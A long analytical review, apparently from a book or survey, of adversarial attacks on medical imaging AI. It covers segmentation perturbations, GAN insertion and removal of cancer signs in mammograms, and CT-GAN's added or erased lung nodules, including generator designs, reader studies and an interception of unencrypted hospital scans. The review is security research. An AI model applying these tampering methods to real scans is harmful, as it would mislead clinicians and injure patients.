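With $\xi = 2$ the attack succeeded on all four organs, and the network barely segmented the liver. Deformation alone did not reach the threshold for any organ, and brightness alone reached it only for the liver and spleen. Combining them had a much stronger effect. The Dice score for the kidneys fell by 12.7 points with deformation, 6.5 with brightness and 34.7 with both. Chen and colleagues suggest that small deformations have little effect alone because the training scans already contained organs in many positions, while brightness changes introduce "shadows and artefacts". The abstract describes a drop in the Dice score "by a pre-specified amount", which is too strong because $\xi$ controls the total disagreement, not the Dice score of a given organ. The spleen's score rose between $\xi = 2$ and $\xi = 3$.

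A more serious concern is that the scores may overstate the harm from deformation. When a deformation moves the edge of the liver, the correct outline moves with it. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they moved the experts' outlines to match, and their loss compares the segmentations before and after the attack without correcting for the shift. If the outlines stayed where they were, a network that followed the shifted liver perfectly would still score lower. That could explain part of the drop from deformation, but hardly a fall from 95% to 11%.

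The claim that people would find the changes hard to recognise is also weakly supported, because it rests on example images and not on a reader study. With $\xi = 2$, pixels changed by an average of 0.074 standard deviations of the scan's brightness. That is small, but the changes could still include a conspicuous shadow. The abstract refers to attacks on different segmentation models, but all the reported results are for one U-Net.

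### Work from 2025 and 2026

Papers with "GAN" and "attack" in the title do not always describe this kind of attack. *Identify Vulnerability of Adversarial Attack on Chest X-Ray Image* (Gopalakrishnan, Joseph and Srikanth, 2025) has a section on "generative adversarial attack", but the attacks in it are FGSM and PGD. The GAN is a defence, meant to find and repair the altered regions, so the paper is not evidence that a GAN can attack a chest X-ray model. It reports 99.12% accuracy on a large public set of chest X-rays, but there are reasons to distrust the figure. The data table lists infiltration twice and gives pneumothorax the same numbers of training, test and validation images as lung masses, so the pneumothorax cases add up to 2,139 instead of the stated 2,194.

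Stronger recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. These attacks can use the victim model in the same way as before. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, 2025) attacks classifiers of breast ultrasound images and, like Song and colleagues' search, leaves the generator unchanged. It searches for a numerical representation of a text prompt that makes the generator produce a subtle, misleading change. Only the early denoising steps are included in the optimisation, which reduces the computation needed. Avoiding retraining is an advantage because training a diffusion model takes a lot of data and medical images are scarce.

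*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses the loss of a chest X-ray classifier to push the generated image away from its original label. It tests three common architectures, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, on atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and on several diseases at once, a broader test than the single U-Net of 2019. However, it counts any change from the original label as a success and judges the images by their similarity to the originals. A thin new line at the edge of a lung barely changes the similarity score for a whole X-ray, but it may be all that distinguishes a pneumothorax from a healthy chest. A high score therefore cannot show that the classifier was wrong, because the generated image may actually show a different condition.

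## Mammograms with signs of cancer inserted or removed

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. A screening examination normally consists of two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal, or CC, view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique, or MLO, view). Cancer can appear as a mass, often with an irregular edge, or as calcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. Both can be very small compared with the breast, so a generator can change the diagnosis with little change to most of the image.

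Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, inserted or removed signs of cancer in mammograms and tested the results on both a diagnostic model and radiologists. They chose this attack because they expected radiologists to catch the alternatives. A radiologist could overrule a model misled by faint noise, and an entirely invented mammogram may clash with the patient's history and earlier images. An altered version of the patient's own mammogram is harder to catch by either means.

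### The classifier and the two generators

The mammograms came from 1,284 women whom the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 366 of them, and the other 918 were still free of it at least a year later. Masses made up 73% of the cancers and calcifications 27%. Zhou and colleagues used images of both breasts from women without cancer but only the affected breast from women with it, which gave 4,346 images. They divided the images by patient, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so no woman's images appeared in more than one group.

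The attacked model was based on VGG11, a standard image network. Each value in its final feature map depends on a square of 406 by 406 pixels, large enough to contain most of the lesions in the data. The model then keeps only the strongest response for each feature, wherever in the breast it occurs, so one suspicious spot can determine the output for the whole image.

Zhou and colleagues trained two generators separately. One takes a mammogram with cancer and outputs a version that should look negative, and the other does the reverse. Each is a U-Net, the same design as the segmentation network that Chen and colleagues attacked, but here it outputs a complete image instead of outlining organs. For a cancer image $y$, the loss of the generator that removes cancer is

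$$L_G = -\ln p\big(G(y)\big) + \frac{\lVert G(y) - y \rVert_2^2}{\lVert y \rVert_2^2}$$

where $p(G(y))$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the altered image is a real negative mammogram. The first term falls as that estimate rises. The second is the sum of the squared pixel changes divided by the sum of the squared pixel values, and it keeps the output close to the input.

If a mass accounts for 1% of the squared pixel values, darkening it by 30% adds only $0.01 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0009$ to the second term, while darkening the whole image by 30% adds 0.09. The generator can therefore redraw a lesion with almost no increase in the loss. The second term also restrains changes to the rest of the breast fairly loosely, because raising the discriminator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the first term by 0.18, twice the amount that darkening the whole image adds.

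The generator trained alone first, learning to reproduce its input until the second term fell below 0.002. The discriminator's final layer trained next, and then the two networks trained against each other.

The discriminator had the same layers as the victim classifier, apart from a new final layer that scored images as real or fake, and it started from the classifier's trained parameters. Zhou and colleagues did this to speed up training, but it also built information about the target into the attack. Early in training, the generator only copied cancer images, so its outputs differed from real negatives mainly in showing cancer, which the discriminator's layers could already detect. To fool the discriminator, the generator had to remove what the classifier had learned to treat as signs of cancer.

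The generator's loss has no term for the victim model's output, unlike AdvGAN's. The victim model still influenced the generator through the discriminator, so the attack was grey-box. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train such generators on widely available mammograms from elsewhere. This would give the attacker enough images, but not the victim model's parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested only one classifier, so their success rate does not show how well an attack developed independently of the victim model would work.

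### How the classifier responded

The test set contained 74 images with cancer and 364 without. The generators altered all of them at two resolutions, both lower than the original. The classifier's threshold for "cancer" was a score of 0.5.

| | 1,728 × 1,408 pixels | 1,024 × 832 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Real cancers classified correctly | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 43 of 74 (58.1%) |
| Of these, "negative" after removal | 42 of 44 (95.5%) | 38 of 43 (88.4%) |
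| Real negatives classified correctly | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 303 of 364 (83.2%) |
| Of these, "cancer" after insertion | 209 of 319 (65.5%) | 202 of 303 (66.7%) |
| Attack success rate overall | 251 of 363 (69.1%) | 240 of 346 (69.4%) |
| AUC on real images | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUC on altered images, labels flipped | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The overall figure of 69.1% mostly reflects insertion, which made up 319 of the 363 attempts. Weighting the two kinds of attack equally would give 80.5%.

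Removal worked much better than insertion, probably because the classifier leaned towards "negative". It missed two in five real cancers, so an altered cancer image probably did not have to change much to be classified as negative. Removal would otherwise seem harder, because the classifier responds to the most suspicious spot, so a removal has to suppress every suspicious spot while an insertion has to create only one.

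The AUC of 0.94 is the clearest evidence that the classifier's scores followed the alterations. Zhou and colleagues calculated it with flipped labels, counting images with cancer inserted as positive, although the women were healthy, and images with cancer removed as negative. In 94% of pairs, the classifier gave the image with cancer inserted a higher score than the image with cancer removed. Measured against the women's real diagnoses, the AUC is only 0.06.

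If the alterations had made no difference, the classifier would have ranked the women as before, with an AUC of 0.82 against their real diagnoses and 0.18 against the flipped labels. If the generators had ruined the images, both values would have been near 0.5. An AUC close to 1 on the flipped labels requires the scores to rise when the generator inserts signs of cancer and fall when it removes them, but it does not establish whether the model is wrong to respond this way.

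The classifier separated the altered images even better than the real ones. Real cancers can be faint, and the negative group included benign findings, which can look suspicious. The generators may have produced clearer examples of the features the classifier responds to than most real mammograms contain. A third of the insertions still scored below the threshold of 0.5. The AUC could nevertheless be 0.94 because it depends only on the order of the scores, and most of these insertions must have scored above most of the removals.

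These results need caution because the classifier missed 30 of the 74 cancers before any attack, and a better one might respond differently. A screening service would also probably choose a lower threshold to miss fewer cancers, which would tend to make removal harder and insertion easier.

The test set was also small. Removal succeeded in 42 of 44 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for its success rate. This interval is too narrow because it treats the images as independent. The 74 images could be two views of each of about 37 women, a tenth of the 366 with cancer.

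A more fundamental problem is that the classifier may have responded to something other than the lesion. The generator redraws the entire image and can leave artefacts anywhere in it, such as the checkerboard patterns GANs are prone to. Lee, Mustafaev and Nishikawa (2023) warn in *Impact of GAN artifacts for simulating mammograms on identifying mammographically occult cancer* that such artefacts may affect how well a model detects cancer. These generators were also trained through a discriminator that began as the victim and shared layers with it, so they may have learned to add a noise-like pattern, as AdvGAN's generator does. Some of the attacks could therefore have succeeded because of noise-like changes rather than the inserted or removed lesion.

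One check would be to pass mammograms through the generator as it was after the first stage of training, when it only copied its input, and see whether the classifier's output changed. Another would be to ask radiologists to diagnose the altered images. Zhou and colleagues report neither test, and they list the effect on radiologists' diagnoses as future work.

### Asking radiologists to spot the fakes

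The five readers in the study all specialised in breast imaging. Four were attending radiologists with between 7 and 14 years of experience, and the fifth was a fellow with less than a year. They looked at one image at a time and answered "real", "not real" or "unsure". They could not go back to an earlier image, and they did not give a diagnosis.

The study had five sessions. In the first, the readers looked at 100 mammograms they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second, they judged another 100 without knowing that all were real. The third contained 436 images, about half of them altered. The fourth was the training session, with 100 examples that each showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. Nobody explained the examples or answered questions. The fifth session repeated the third with 440 new images.

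The task was unreliable even in the second session, which contained no fakes. Three readers recognised only 53% to 60% of the mammograms as real. One of them, Reader 4, recognised 94% of the real images in the next session, when half the images were fake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing some fakes helped the readers to recognise real images.

The table compares the third session with the fifth, at the higher resolution.

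| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught, before → after training | Real images recognised | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

The widely quoted range of 29% to 71% is the share of fakes that the readers caught before training. The press release from UPMC, the hospital system that supplied the mammograms, wrongly describes it as their accuracy in telling real images from fake ones, which was between 53% and 82%. The difference matters because a reader could catch every fake by calling every image fake.

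Reader 2, for example, caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes after training but recognised 16 points fewer of the real images. She seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. Reader 5 caught fewer fakes after training, and by the fifth session she was slightly more likely to call a real image fake than to recognise a fake. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the other four readers "at no or little cost", but in their figures the share of correct answers rose for one reader, stayed the same for another and fell for three.

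They also suggest that training works better for experienced radiologists. Readers 2 and 3, who caught more fakes after training, had 13 and 12 years of experience, but Reader 1 had 14 years and gained almost nothing. The best reader, both before and after training, had seven years. Five readers are too few to settle the question. Taking longer didn't help much either. Reader 4 spent 51 minutes on the third session, about seven seconds per image, while Reader 5 spent 136 minutes and did little better than guessing.

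Zhou and colleagues defend the extra false alarms on the grounds that further checks are a small burden compared with a missed attack. That depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of every 10,000 mammograms were fake, Reader 4, after training, would catch about seven of them and wrongly reject about 500 real ones. A hospital could hardly investigate 70 false alarms for every attack it found. Half the images in the study were fake, which made the problem much less visible.

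The test was easier than ordinary practice in that the readers were looking for fakes, whereas a radiologist at work normally has no reason to suspect one. The CT-GAN study separately tested unsuspecting radiologists with CT scans. The mammogram test was also harder than ordinary practice, because the readers had only a single image, without the other view, the patient's history or her earlier mammograms.

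### The earlier CycleGAN study

Three years earlier, in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) had asked radiologists to assess images for cancer as well as tampering. Their study therefore gives some idea of whether the altered images lead to the wrong diagnosis, but they did not test a diagnostic model.

The study used 680 mammograms of 334 patients from two public collections, BCDR and INbreast; 318 showed a possible cancer and 362 came from healthy controls. The labels were less reliable than Pittsburgh's biopsy results, because the INbreast cancer group included findings graded 3 on the standard reporting scale, which means "probably benign".

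Becker and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate healthy mammograms into cancerous ones and back. Early in training, it adjusted brightness and contrast over the whole image. Then it added or removed glandular tissue, which made the breast look denser or less dense. Later it began to thicken the skin, which can be a sign of cancer. It added and removed masses only towards the end of training. It tended to build new masses on existing structures, such as islands of breast tissue, and sometimes turned large benign calcifications into soft-tissue masses. Adding lesions generally produced more realistic results than removing them.

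One would expect this order from unpaired training, since a difference in overall density is easier to learn than a small mass. It also means the alterations were not confined to the lesion.

In the first experiment the images were 256 by 256 pixels, small enough to train the network on a personal computer with a gaming graphics card. After about 160,000 training steps, grid-like patterns made the fakes easy to spot, so Becker and colleagues used an earlier version of the network. They showed 30 original and 30 altered images to three radiologists, two with five years of experience and one fellow. The radiologists, who knew that a computer had modified some of the images, rated the likelihood of cancer in each from 1 to 5 and said whether they thought it had been modified.

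Becker and colleagues scored readers against the original diagnosis, so only an AUC below 0.5 would mean that a reader tended to follow the alteration. One radiologist's AUC for cancer fell from 0.85 on the original images to 0.63 on the altered ones (p = 0.06). The other two did no worse on the altered images, where their AUCs rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and from 0.67 to 0.69. The radiologist whose AUC fell was also the only one who detected the alterations better than chance, with an AUC of 0.66. The other two scored 0.48 and 0.50.

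The second experiment used images of 512 by 408 pixels and up to eight graphics cards. The radiologists read 72 images, some of them from a hospital collection that the network had not seen in training. This time all three were worse at detecting cancer in the altered images, with AUCs falling from 0.78 to 0.69, from 0.77 to 0.59 and from 0.84 to 0.60. They could also now tell which images had been altered, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97.

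The fall in cancer detection was significant for only the third of the three radiologists (p = 0.02, against 0.12 and 0.10 for the others), although the abstract describes it as significant for all three. It was also significant when Becker and colleagues combined the three results (p = 0.008). Their conclusion that doctors would misdiagnose "a substantial proportion of small mammographic images" is also too strong for the first experiment, where two of the three radiologists were unaffected.

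In both experiments, the alterations made diagnosis harder for radiologists but did not reverse it. Their lowest AUC on altered images was 0.59, whereas the Pittsburgh classifier's fell to 0.06. The two studies used different generators and mammograms, so this difference does not prove that radiologists are harder to mislead than classifiers. The near-total reversal in Pittsburgh was seen in one classifier, and there is no comparable result for people reading mammograms.

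### Resolution

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of image resolution. Becker and colleagues found that larger images made the alterations more visible, whereas Zhou and colleagues concluded that their higher-resolution fakes were harder for radiologists to recognise and more likely to fool the classifier.

The evidence for the Pittsburgh conclusion is weaker than it appears. For the classifier, it rests on the AUC, which was 0.94 at the higher resolution and 0.79 at the lower one. The higher resolution improved the ranking of the altered images as a whole, but the attacks changed almost the same share of the classifier's correct answers at both resolutions, 69.1% and 69.4%. Removal succeeded somewhat more often at the higher resolution and insertion slightly less often.

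Only two of the radiologists, Readers 1 and 2, saw both sets, so the comparison between resolutions depends on them. Before training, Reader 1 caught 61% of the fakes at the lower resolution and 29% at the higher one, while Reader 2 caught 31% at the lower resolution and 51% at the higher one. Both gave more correct answers overall at the lower resolution, but Reader 2 improved only from 58% to 61%, entirely by recognising more of the real images.

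Several things besides resolution changed between the Zurich experiments. Before the second reading, the radiologists learned the results of the first, the name of the method and roughly what artefacts to expect, which alone could have helped them spot the fakes. Becker and colleagues had also stopped enlarging the training set with rotated and rescaled copies, and they used a newer version of their software.

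The studies also used different image sizes. Even Pittsburgh's smaller images had four times as many pixels as Zurich's larger ones, so both results could be right. Becker and colleagues suggest that their artefacts arose because larger images contain finer texture and because 680 mammograms were too few for the generator to learn it. Zhou and colleagues had over six times as many images, and their generator began by learning to copy its input. With more pixels, a poorly trained generator has more chances to make visible mistakes, but a better one can use the extra detail to draw a convincing lesion.

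Neither study worked at the resolution that radiologists use. The larger of the Pittsburgh originals measured 4,096 by 3,328 pixels, each covering 0.07 mm. Shrinking such an image to 1,728 by 1,408 leaves less than a fifth of the pixels, each about 0.17 mm across. In an image 256 pixels high, each pixel would cover about 1.1 mm, more than the width of many calcifications. Small images hide both a generator's mistakes and real signs of cancer. The loss of those signs may be why the Zurich radiologists did only moderately well on the originals. A real attack would need a full-size image that still looks real when a radiologist zooms in, and these experiments do not show that either generator could produce one.

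### Later mammography research

Adding noise has been a more common way to attack mammogram classifiers. *Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier* (2020) describes its FGSM attack as the first on such a classifier. The Zurich study does not contradict that claim, because it tested only people.

The Pittsburgh group also used noise in an attack. In *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024; a different Zhou) attacked a model that compares a woman's current mammogram with a healthy one from about a year earlier. They used images of 590 women, 293 of whom had cancer. The attacker had access only to a separate model that reads a single examination, and altered only the current image.

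The attack exploits the model's comparison of a woman's current mammogram with an earlier one. The two usually differ more if she has developed cancer than if she has stayed healthy. The attack generates a series of noisy versions of the current mammogram, then keeps the one closest to the earlier mammogram if the woman has cancer, or the one farthest from it if she is healthy. This reduced the target model's AUC from 0.704 to 0.205, while PGD reduced it to 0.289. The attack was weaker when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target, with an AUC of 0.418.

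Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones may not expose an inserted or removed cancer. If a generator removes a cancer, the current image becomes more like the earlier healthy one. An inserted cancer looks like disease that developed since the earlier mammogram, which is what screening is meant to find. The earlier mammogram could still reveal changes to the rest of the breast, but the lesion itself need not suggest tampering.

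The group has also tried to make classifiers more robust. In the 2021 press release, Shandong Wu, the study's senior author, named training on adversarial images as a next step. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, using a public Chinese collection and a dataset the same size as the GAN study's (1,284 women and 4,346 images). But they trained against PGD noise, so their results do not show whether a classifier can learn to resist inserted and removed lesions.

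Other researchers have improved the generation of mammograms, mostly with diffusion models, to make up for a shortage of training data. In *MAM-E* (2024), a radiologist with 30 years of experience rated a mixture of real and synthetic mammograms and could not tell them apart (AUC 0.49). Only one radiologist took part, and the synthetic images were of invented patients. *MAM-E* also in-painted masses into healthy mammograms, which is closer to what an attacker would do, but no radiologist assessed those images.

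Newer models give more control over the lesion. Li and Li (2025), in *Joint Holistic and Lesion Controllable Mammogram Synthesis via Gated Conditional Diffusion Model*, use a condition that marks the breast, the lesion and the zone between them, so that the lesion and breast fit together. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a model that takes a lesion from one mammogram and blends it into another. When the model puts back a lesion it had removed, the result is similar to the original but not identical, so the model is not just pasting in a copy. In-painting could also help answer the question that the Pittsburgh study left open. A researcher could redraw the same area once with a lesion and once with healthy tissue, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and see which version changes the classifier's output.

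Having two views of each breast also makes an attack harder. A mass in the CC view should normally have a counterpart at a matching position in the MLO view, but both the Zurich and the Pittsburgh generators altered each image separately. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) describes a model that generates both views together by storing them as colour channels of a single image. A non-expert checked whether the two views seemed to belong to the same patient in 500 of the results, and the paper reports that the anatomy was consistent. Measures of the overlap between the views still differed clearly from those of 2,500 real examinations. The model also creates both images from scratch, whereas an attacker would have to make matching changes to two of one woman's existing images.

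## CT scans with lung nodules added or erased

A CT (computed tomography) scan consists of hundreds of X-ray slices through the body. A fake tumour must be consistent from one slice to the next, which is a stricter requirement than consistency between the two views of a mammogram. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a conditional GAN that adds lung nodules to CT scans or erases them. They had radiologists and a diagnostic model diagnose the altered scans, whereas the Pittsburgh mammogram study had not asked its radiologists for a diagnosis.

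A nodule is a small, usually round growth in the lung. Most nodules under 8 mm across are harmless. Larger ones may be cancer, and having several large ones raises the risk further. An attacker can therefore change the likely diagnosis by changing a nodule's size.

### Redrawing a small cube

A chest scan of 600 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels, has about 157 million voxels (3D pixels). According to Mirsky and colleagues, the best GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels. Shrinking the scan would have blurred the nodules, and a radiologist would have noticed the low resolution, so the team cut out a cube 32 voxels on each side, which has only 32,768 voxels.

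They then blank the central cube of 16 voxels a side, an eighth of the volume, and the generator fills it in. The remaining margin, 8 voxels thick on every side, shows the generator where a blood vessel enters the gap or where the lung wall runs, which matters because tumours often grow attached to such structures. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), which later reused the method, gives the outer cube's side as 32 mm, so each voxel measures 1 mm and the gap can hold a nodule up to 16 mm across.

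CT-GAN's generator is a three-dimensional version of pix2pix, conditioned on the blanked cube. Its discriminator, unlike Pathak and colleagues', also receives the surroundings, so a seam lowers the generator's score. Random variation comes from dropout, which switches off parts of the generator at random during training, rather than from a list of random numbers.

In-painting also avoids the resolution problem of the mammogram studies, because CT-GAN returns the scan at its original size.

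### Two generators

The surroundings of a blanked cube don't reveal whether there was a tumour in the middle, so a generator trained on a mixture of healthy and diseased cubes could draw either. Mirsky and colleagues therefore trained two generators with the same architecture on different examples. One was trained only on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it always draws a large nodule. The other was trained only on harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it leaves at most a speck that a radiologist would ignore.

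Mirsky and colleagues took their training examples from a public collection of 888 CT scans, in which radiologists had marked 1,186 nodules. Only 169 of these were between 10 and 16 mm across. Flipping, shifting and rotating them produced 11,323 training cubes, but the first generator still learned what a large nodule looks like from 169 cases. For the second generator, they took 867 tiny nodules from scans in which radiologists had found nothing, and enlarged the set in the same way to 58,089 cubes. Training each GAN took 26 hours on a single graphics card.

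The researchers first tried CycleGAN, but it could not add realistic cancer to three-dimensional samples. They suggest that the anatomy was too complex for the small number of examples. Pix2pix needs paired images, which in-painting can make from any real cube by using a blanked version as the input and the original as the target.

The method processes the images before and after the generator runs so that the results fit the scan. CT scanners differ in the spacing of their slices, so it first brings every cube to the same scale, and it adjusts the contrast to make faint structures easier to learn. Afterwards it reverses both steps. Rescaling leaves the tissue too smooth, so the method adds noise to hide this. One attempt to erase a cancer failed because there was too much noise, and a reader took the hazy area for another form of cancer.

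### The model under attack

The diagnostic model came from Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, and had won the Data Science Bowl 2017, a lung cancer contest with 1,972 teams. It works in two stages. A detection network marks everything in the lungs that might be a nodule. A second network then takes the five strongest candidates, estimates for each the probability $p_i$ that it is cancer, and combines the estimates into one probability for the patient:

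$$P = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i=1}^{5}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_0$ is a small probability of cancer that none of the five nodules explains. The formula treats each nodule as an independent possible cause, so one highly suspicious nodule is enough for a high score.

Suppose $p_0$ is 0.02 and a healthy patient has five candidates with a probability of 0.02 each. The model gives the patient an 11% chance of cancer. If an attacker replaces one candidate with a nodule that scores 0.9, the chance rises to 91%. A patient with one nodule at 0.9, another at 0.6 and three at 0.02 has a 96% chance, and erasing the worst nodule lowers it only to 64%. An attacker can therefore produce a cancer diagnosis by adding one convincing nodule, but has to deal with every suspicious nodule to get a healthy result.

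This model was not used to train CT-GAN, so the generators could not have learned noise-like patterns that only the victim model responds to, as the Pittsburgh generators might have. Ordinary GAN artefacts could still explain the result, but they would have to raise the score when a nodule is added and lower it when one is removed. The simpler explanation is that the model responded to the nodules.

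Liao and colleagues trained their detection network partly on a public set of 888 patients with 1,186 marked nodules. CT-GAN's collection has the same counts, so the two are almost certainly the same set. If the trial's scans also came from it, the network had already been trained on some of the real nodules, which would inflate its measured performance on the unaltered scans.

### Radiologists who did not know

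Mirsky and colleagues hired three radiologists to diagnose 100 scans, 70 of them altered. The first 80 scans were a blind trial, in which the radiologists did not know about the attack. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer erased and 20 were authentic. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan and could see all of it, including how a nodule joined the surrounding tissue.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the readings of scans with added nodules and called the patient healthy in 94% of the readings of scans with erased ones. Poor reading cannot explain these errors, because on the authentic scans the radiologists and the model together found an average of 97.5% of the cancer patients and raised no false alarms. One radiologist remarked on some noise where a cancer had been erased, but none of them reported anything else unusual.

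The fake nodules also looked serious. The radiologists' consensus was that all of these patients needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy (removal of tissue for testing). The most experienced radiologists gave the highest malignancy ratings.

CT-GAN's altered scans mostly led the model and expert radiologists to the same false conclusion. The model therefore hardly malfunctioned, which makes CT-GAN an odd sort of attack on a model, although Mirsky and colleagues call it an effective adversarial attack on machine learning.

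The trial left out earlier scans, which a radiologist would normally have. These would show that an erased nodule used to be there, or that a large one had appeared suddenly. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could imitate a nodule growing over several scans by adding its diameter as a condition, but left this out of the version they tested.

### Two sets of figures after the warning

The radiologists learned about the attack before reading the last 20 scans, of which five had cancer added and five had cancer erased. The introduction of *CT-GAN* states that they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with erased cancer. The results section gives attack success rates of 70% and 90%.

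The second pair probably includes the diagnostic model. Three radiologists reading five scans makes 15 readings in each group, and 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 of them. If the model was wrong about all five scans in each group, the totals become 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70% and 90%. Including the model also accounts for a smaller difference in the blind trial, where the figures are 99% and 94% in the introduction and 99.2% and 95.8% in the results section. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages.

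| Attack | Radiologists misled | Model misled, as implied | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, blind | 89 of 90 (99%) | 30 of 30 | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Erased, blind | 85 of 90 (94%) | 30 of 30 | 115 of 120 (95.8%) |
| Added, after the warning | 9 of 15 (60%) | 5 of 5 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Erased, after the warning | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 5 | 18 of 20 (90%) |

All eight percentages fit. The lower pair is the right one for judging the effect of a warning, because nobody can warn the model, and including its results understates how much the warning helped. The press used the lower pair too. *Hospital viruses*, Ben-Gurion University's repost of an April 2019 Washington Post story, gives the radiologists' results as 60% and 87%.

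The warning helped far more with added nodules than with erased ones, probably because a suspicious reader can examine the edges of an added nodule, while a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue somewhere in a large pair of lungs. But each percentage is based on only five scans. With 15 readings, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 36% to 80%, even if one treats readings of the same scan as independent.

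Mirsky and colleagues also measured how well the warned radiologists could identify tampering. The radiologists were right about added nodules 61% of the time and erased ones 39% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers, so in practice they might not have reported their suspicions. One radiologist (R2 in the study) noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. Mirsky and colleagues take this as a sign that training could help radiologists, though it helped the mammogram readers in Pittsburgh very little.

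### Did the model fail every time?

The introduction also claims that the screening model "misdiagnosed 100% of the tampered patients". This agrees with the rest of the evidence for added nodules, but conflicts with the detailed results of the blind trial for erased ones, where the model found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans. By those results, the model misdiagnosed 26 of the 30 scans with erased nodules (87%) and 56 of the 60 altered scans overall (93%).

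The 95.8% average in the results section seems to be based on the model missing all 30. With 26 it would be 92.5%. The two passages may count different things. Mirsky and colleagues scored the readers both by nodule and by patient, and the model may have missed the erased nodule in those four scans but flagged the patient because of something else in the lungs. The formula for combining nodules makes this quite possible. Either way, the attacker wanted those four patients to appear healthy, and the model did not classify them that way. The Washington Post story makes only the safe claim that the model was wrong about false tumours every time.

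Four failures in 30 don't change the overall result, but they matter when comparing adding cancer with removing it. Adding cancer was the more reliable attack on this model, while removing it was more reliable against the Pittsburgh classifier, which missed far more real cancers in unaltered scans.

### Pasting in a nodule without a generator

An attacker could copy a tumour from another patient's scan without using a GAN, but Mirsky and colleagues list several obstacles. Scanners leave their own noise patterns, so the copy may not match the tissue around it. Copying a nodule from elsewhere in the same scan avoids this mismatch, but radiologists examine nodules closely enough to become suspicious of a duplicate. Someone using ordinary editing software would also have to make the nodule's attachment to a vessel or the lung wall look right in every slice, and finish before the radiologist opened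 the scan.

As a control, they gave R2 scans with crudely pasted nodules. R2 identified all ten as fake, but also called three authentic scans fake.

R2 knew about the attack, so R2's ten out of ten should be compared with the result for the warned radiologists, who caught 6 of the 15 added nodules between them. R2's score is clearly better, but some of the difference may be due to R2, who was the one who had spotted the telltale pattern in the GAN's work. The three false alarms suggest that R2 was also quick to answer "fake", which makes a perfect score easier to reach. Even so, the control supports the limited conclusion that crude pasting fails against a suspicious radiologist, while CT-GAN often succeeds.

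The control doesn't establish that the attack needs a GAN, because it used only the weakest alternative. A careful paste that matched the noise and blended the edges would be a harder test. The control also covered only added nodules. Even copying a patch of healthy lung over a real nodule might be enough to hide it, because the warned radiologists were so poor at spotting erasures.

There is even less reason to use a generator if only the model has to be misled. Liao and colleagues trained their networks to find nodules and judge whether they are cancer, and that training did not reward them for detecting whether a nodule belongs to the patient. A pasted tumour is a real tumour in most respects, so the model might well accept it. The control does not show whether it would, because it tested a radiologist. The generator mainly helps to deceive people, and it also saves time because it works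 in milliseconds and needs no artist.

### From an altered scan to a harmed patient

In an authorised test at a hospital in Israel, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted CT scans of a medical dummy on their way from the scanner. The hospital's network carried the scans unencrypted, and its software supplier said that this was normal among the supplier's customers. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the hospital and the supplier.

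Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor and security researcher, told the Washington Post that a false diagnosis would not lead straight to surgery, radiation or chemotherapy, because there are further steps first. A biopsy of an invented tumour would find nothing. But Dameff also mentioned the distress of a cancer diagnosis and its consequences for insurance, and that harm would be enough for some attackers. In one of Mirsky and colleagues' scenarios, a political candidate withdraws from an election after learning of a cancer that does not exist. There are fewer safeguards against an erased tumour, because a patient whose scan looks clear usually has no reason to return for more tests.

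In July 2019 the US health department (HHS) described the attack to hospitals in a briefing, *Medical Device Image Tampering*. Its reference to manipulating CT and MRI scanning equipment is misleading, because the attack alters the images, not the scanner. The briefing also repeats Mirsky's statement that the attack would work for brain tumours, heart disease, blood clots, fractures and other conditions. That may be true, but the reader trials covered only lung nodules on CT. *CT-GAN* includes example images of brain tumours on MRI but does not report a trial on them.

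### Later work on three-dimensional scans

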